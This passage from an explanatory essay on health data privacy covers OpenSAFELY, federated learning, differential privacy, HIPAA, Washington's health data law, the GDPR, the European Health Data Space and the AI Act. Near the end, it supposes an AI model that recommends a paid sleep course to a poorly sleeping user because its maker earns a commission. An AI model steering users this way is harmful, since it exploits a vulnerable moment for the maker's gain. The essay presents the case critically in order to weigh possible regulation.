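2. She writes code that defines the patients and facts she needs, and tests it on dummy data, which has the right format but describes nobody.
3. She submits the code. It runs on the real records inside secure systems controlled by the custodians, at TPP or Optum, the companies that supply most English GPs with record software.
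4. She looks at the resulting tables and charts in a secure viewer called Airlock, and asks for the ones she wants to take out.
5. Output checkers decide whether those results could identify anybody.
6. She receives the approved results. A public log shows who ran code on the records and when.

The checkers have to pass an exam and can't see the raw data either, according to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025). They are needed because even a simple count can expose someone. If one table shows 41 people under 50 with HIV in a town and another shows 40 under 49, exactly one 49-year-old there has HIV. Rounding both counts to the nearest five gives 40 in each table, which hides that person.

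The platform's first paper, published in Nature, was the world's largest analysis of COVID-19 risk factors, according to the Bennett Institute's *What is OpenSAFELY* (2020). The researchers analysed the records of about 17 million adults, nearly 11,000 of whom had died, without taking away a copy of anyone's record. After adjustment for age, illness and deprivation, men died at a rate 59% higher than women, and Black and South Asian people at a rate almost 50% higher than white people. Findings from the platform informed the government's scientific advisers and its vaccine committee.

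The main drawback is that the work is slower and less convenient. A researcher who can't browse the records may miss errors in them, and she has to wait for the checkers. These drawbacks seem modest compared with the benefit of keeping 58 million records off researchers' laptops.

Some exposure remains. A few of the platform's developers can see the tables, with codes in place of names, so that they can build the tools. A secure environment also controls how people use data but not for what purpose. GP leaders objected to the Foresight model even though NHS England kept it inside its own secure system. A published finding about diabetes also applies to diabetics who never agreed to the study.

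### Keeping data on the device

A watch and a phone can work out how long someone slept without sending anything to the company that made them. If the company has no copy, thieves can't steal one from its servers, a court can't order it to hand one over, and a buyer can't acquire one if the company goes bankrupt. But the data is still on the phone, where a partner who knows the PIN can find it. The company also writes the software, so it could start collecting the data with an update.

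Few people can buy a wearable that lets them keep their health data private. *Enabling secure and self determined health data sharing and consent management* (Welzel, Ostermann and colleagues, 2025) cites a test of 13 wearable providers in which none of the apps with an online connection worked fully offline or let users restrict the data sent. Welzel and colleagues point out that many manufacturers make money from the data, so they have little reason to give users control unless regulators or the public push them.

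Local processing can also make the answers worse, because the most capable AI models are too large for a phone. Apple's compromise, introduced in 2024, is to send harder requests to special servers. It says the servers delete the data after replying, and it publishes their software so that outsiders can check. Users still have to trust Apple, but less than if it only promised to delete the data.

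On-device processing does little to prevent manipulation, because an app can detect that a user has slept badly and then offer them sleeping tablets without any data leaving the phone.

### Training without pooling records

Federated training lets several hospitals train one AI model while each keeps its own records. A coordinator sends every hospital the current model. Each hospital trains it on its own patients and returns the adjusted internal numbers, and the coordinator averages them, giving more weight to hospitals with more patients. If a hospital with 3,000 patients moves one of these numbers to 0.6, and a hospital with 1,000 moves it to 0.2, the new value is

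(3,000 × 0.6 + 1,000 × 0.2) / 4,000 = 0.5

The coordinator then sends out the new model, and they repeat the process many times.

Training a model across hospitals without pooling their records avoids creating a central store that somebody could steal or reuse. But the updates each hospital sends back contain traces of its records, and researchers have reconstructed training images from such updates. Secure aggregation reduces that risk by using encryption so that the coordinator sees only the hospitals' combined total. The finished model may still have memorised something about a patient.

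Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise during training. For any possible result, it guarantees that

P(result with her record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without her record)

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. If ε is 0.1, including her record can make a result at most about 11% likelier. If ε is 1, it can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely. Stronger protection needs more noise, which tends to obscure rare diseases first, so patients with unusual conditions pay most of the cost in accuracy.

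Differential privacy hides whether any one person contributed data, but it deliberately preserves the general patterns in that data. Even if it worked perfectly, a company could still use those patterns to infer things about someone from other people's data, and the model's owner could use them to sell things.

### Why a personal assistant is harder

The same formula explains why research can avoid exposing people more easily than personal advice can. A good study of 17 million people gives almost the same answer with or without any one of them. But an assistant's advice has to depend on the person asking, so a reply about a woman's blood test is useless to her if ChatGPT would have been almost as likely to give it without the test.

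So the assistant must read her data, but it doesn't have to keep the data afterwards, train on it, or bring it up when she asks for a restaurant, let alone give it to an advertiser. She would lose little medical benefit if it stopped doing most of these things. Keeping the data does help, because a cholesterol result is more informative when compared with last year's. She could keep the old results herself and supply them each time, but many people wouldn't bother, just as OpenAI's testers mostly didn't use the separate health space.

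To get the health benefit from a personal assistant, people have to let it read their data, but they mostly don't have to accept further exposure afterward. Engineering can prevent some of that exposure, though a company that profits from it needs another reason to do so.

### American law

HIPAA covers health insurers, clearinghouses that process billing data, and health care providers who bill electronically. It also binds contractors that handle patient data for any of these groups.

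HIPAA doesn't cover most consumer chatbots because the company works for the user, not for a hospital or insurer. But if a hospital hires the same company to summarise its patients' notes, HIPAA applies to that work. A patient who uses a chatbot at home and sees her doctor use it at the clinic could easily assume that the same rules cover both uses.

HIPAA also lets a hospital use records for treatment, payment and its own operations without asking patients. Once the hospital has removed identifiers to the law's standard, HIPAA no longer restricts what it does with the data, including contributing it to an AI model. Outside HIPAA, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, as it did against GoodRx and BetterHelp, but it usually acts after a company has shared the data.

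Washington State wrote its My Health My Data Act, which has applied to most companies since March 2024, largely to fill this gap. Its main rules are:

- A company may collect health data only with consent for a stated purpose, or as far as necessary to provide something the consumer asked for.
- Sharing the data needs separate consent, unless it is necessary for what the consumer asked for.
- Selling it needs a signed authorisation that expires after a year.
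- Consumers can have their data deleted, and they can sue.

The act defines health data unusually broadly, including biometric data and health information that a company infers from data that isn't about health. Target's pregnancy estimates would therefore count, even though the women hadn't told the company they were pregnant. The act also bars companies from using a virtual boundary around a clinic to track visitors or send them health-related ads.

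But the act protects only people in Washington and people whose data is handled there. It also relies heavily on consent, which Turow and colleagues give good reason to distrust. It does rule out consent hidden in general terms of use or obtained through deceptive design.

### European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects health data no matter who holds it. Article 9 forbids using health or genetic data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, medical care, or research with safeguards. Biometric data gets this protection automatically only when a company uses it to identify someone, but a pulse reading also qualifies if it reveals something about health. In 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that an online order for a pharmacy-only medicine counts as health data, whether or not the medicine requires a prescription.

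The European Commission proposed loosening the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal left the definition of sensitive data unchanged (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*) but added an exception for AI. Member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*). They would keep the current definition of personal data but allow AI training on sensitive data with new safeguards (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

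The exception may prove narrow. As proposed, it applied only where a company doesn't aim to use sensitive data but some remains in the material anyway, and an earlier compromise text limited it to incidental and residual cases. A company that scrapes the web and picks up somebody's blog about her cancer fits that description, but one that invites hundreds of millions of people to ask about their health would find it hard to call what they disclose incidental.

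Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that companies could train AI on ordinary personal data without consent if they had a "legitimate interest", though people would keep a right to object. The privacy group noyb calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that AI companies could use all the personal data they hold with almost no limits. That claim is too broad for health data, because a legitimate interest doesn't lift the ban in Article 9.

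But noyb is right that member states moved towards the companies. In June, the Council presidency wanted to mention legitimate interest only in the preamble, partly to avoid creating a special regime for AI, according to its note *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). By October, the text had an article on it. None of this is law yet. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February, and Parliament must then negotiate with the Council.

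The European Health Data Space, an EU law, will open health records across the bloc to secondary use, much as OpenSAFELY does in England. It came into force in March 2025, but its rules on secondary use start in March 2029 for most data and in March 2031 for the rest, such as genomes, according to the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*.

A researcher or company will have to apply to a public body for a permit. Under the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, that body must check that the purpose is allowed and the data is necessary. If the applicant wants individual records with codes in place of names, the body must also check that anonymous data wouldn't be enough. The permit holder then works in a secure environment and can download only non-personal results.

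The European Health Data Space Regulation permits uses of patients' records that include scientific research, official statistics and training AI systems, and forbids uses that include advertising, developing harmful products, and discriminatory decisions about insurance or jobs, according to A&O Shearman's *European Health Data Space Regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems*. A company would be able to learn from the records but not use them to target those patients with ads, which is close to what a defender of the duty to share data should want. Officials will have to decide whether a model trained on the records can leave the secure environment, since it may retain traces of them.

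People can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds. Welzel and colleagues cite research in which 88% preferred to be asked first, so many Europeans may not like being included by default. The opt-out also has two large gaps. Countries may override it for some public-interest purposes, and it doesn't affect permits already issued. Someone who opts out after a permit is issued could therefore remain in a study until it expires, and permits can last ten years and be extended once for up to ten more.

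The EU's AI Act restricts what AI systems do to people, whatever data they use. Three of its bans, in force since February 2025, are especially relevant:

- **Manipulation.** An AI system may not use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision.
- **Exploiting vulnerability.** It may not exploit a weakness due to age, disability, or a particular social or economic situation to distort what someone does.
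- **Emotion recognition.** Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons.

The first two bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A chatbot could covertly steer someone into a bad purchase without reaching that threshold. Illness isn't on the list of vulnerabilities, although disability is, and many illnesses amount to one. The emotion ban would stop an employer from using Harari's bracelet to monitor staff moods, but it doesn't apply to a companion chatbot at home.

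These bans may still change. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Council confirmed a deal to amend the Act, but the changes it lists concern other matters, such as AI literacy and duties for high-risk systems.

### Limiting collection or limiting use

Washington's act is mostly meant to stop companies from gathering health data they don't need. The AI Act's bans and the European Health Data Space's list of forbidden purposes limit what people may do with data or AI. The GDPR has some limits of each kind.

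Limits on collection are attractive because they still protect people when promises about how data will be used fail. Singapore's police could use contact-tracing data because the government had it, and OpenAI could loosen its rules on training because it already had the conversations. If a law prevents collection, nobody has to predict every future use of the data or trust every future owner. Outsiders can also partly check compliance, for example by looking at what an app sends over the network.

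Defenders of limits on use reply that most of the harm from data, and all of the benefit, comes from using it. If hospitals collected less data, more patients would suffer the harm from non-use that Jones and colleagues describe. Collection limits also do little to prevent inference, because data from a small minority can expose people like Anna. A ban on using health inferences to set insurance prices would protect her regardless of how the insurer made the inferences.

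Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to look after her general health. Her watch records five nights of poor sleep, and the assistant recommends an $80 sleep course on which the assistant's maker earns a commission.

Limits on collection hardly affect this recommendation. The assistant needs her sleep data to do what she asked, so Washington's act would let it collect the data. The maker could even leave the data on her phone and send every phone the same catalogue of products, from which the assistant picks the course. The maker would learn that she sleeps badly only if she tapped the offer, but she would see the same advice at the same vulnerable moment. The limits would, however, prevent the maker from building a central list of poor sleepers that it could sell or lose.

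A limit on how data is used can address the recommendation itself, but it has to be more specific than "use health data only for health". The maker would reply that a sleep course is for her health, and it might be right. The European Health Data Space's ban on advertising wouldn't help, because it covers data obtained under its permits, not data a user gives her own assistant. The AI Act's bans probably wouldn't apply either, since losing $80 is unlikely to count as significant harm. Under the GDPR, the maker would probably need her explicit consent to use her sleep data for advertising, but it could argue that the recommendation is advice.

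Lawmakers could require the assistant to say that it noticed her sleep and that its maker earns a commission. She could then judge the reasons for herself, which would make the recommendation more like persuasion. But disclosure may not be enough. Telling people that Wei and colleagues' chatbot was sensing their bodies made no clear difference to how much it changed their opinions.

A stricter rule would forbid commissions from affecting health recommendations at all. Regulators could test compliance by running the assistant on the same sleep records with the commission switched on and off. If it recommended the course to 30% of poor sleepers without the commission and 45% with it, the commission would account for a third of the recommendations in the second run, even if every one sounded reasonable. Only the company can run that test now, so the rule would also have to give regulators access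 to the system.
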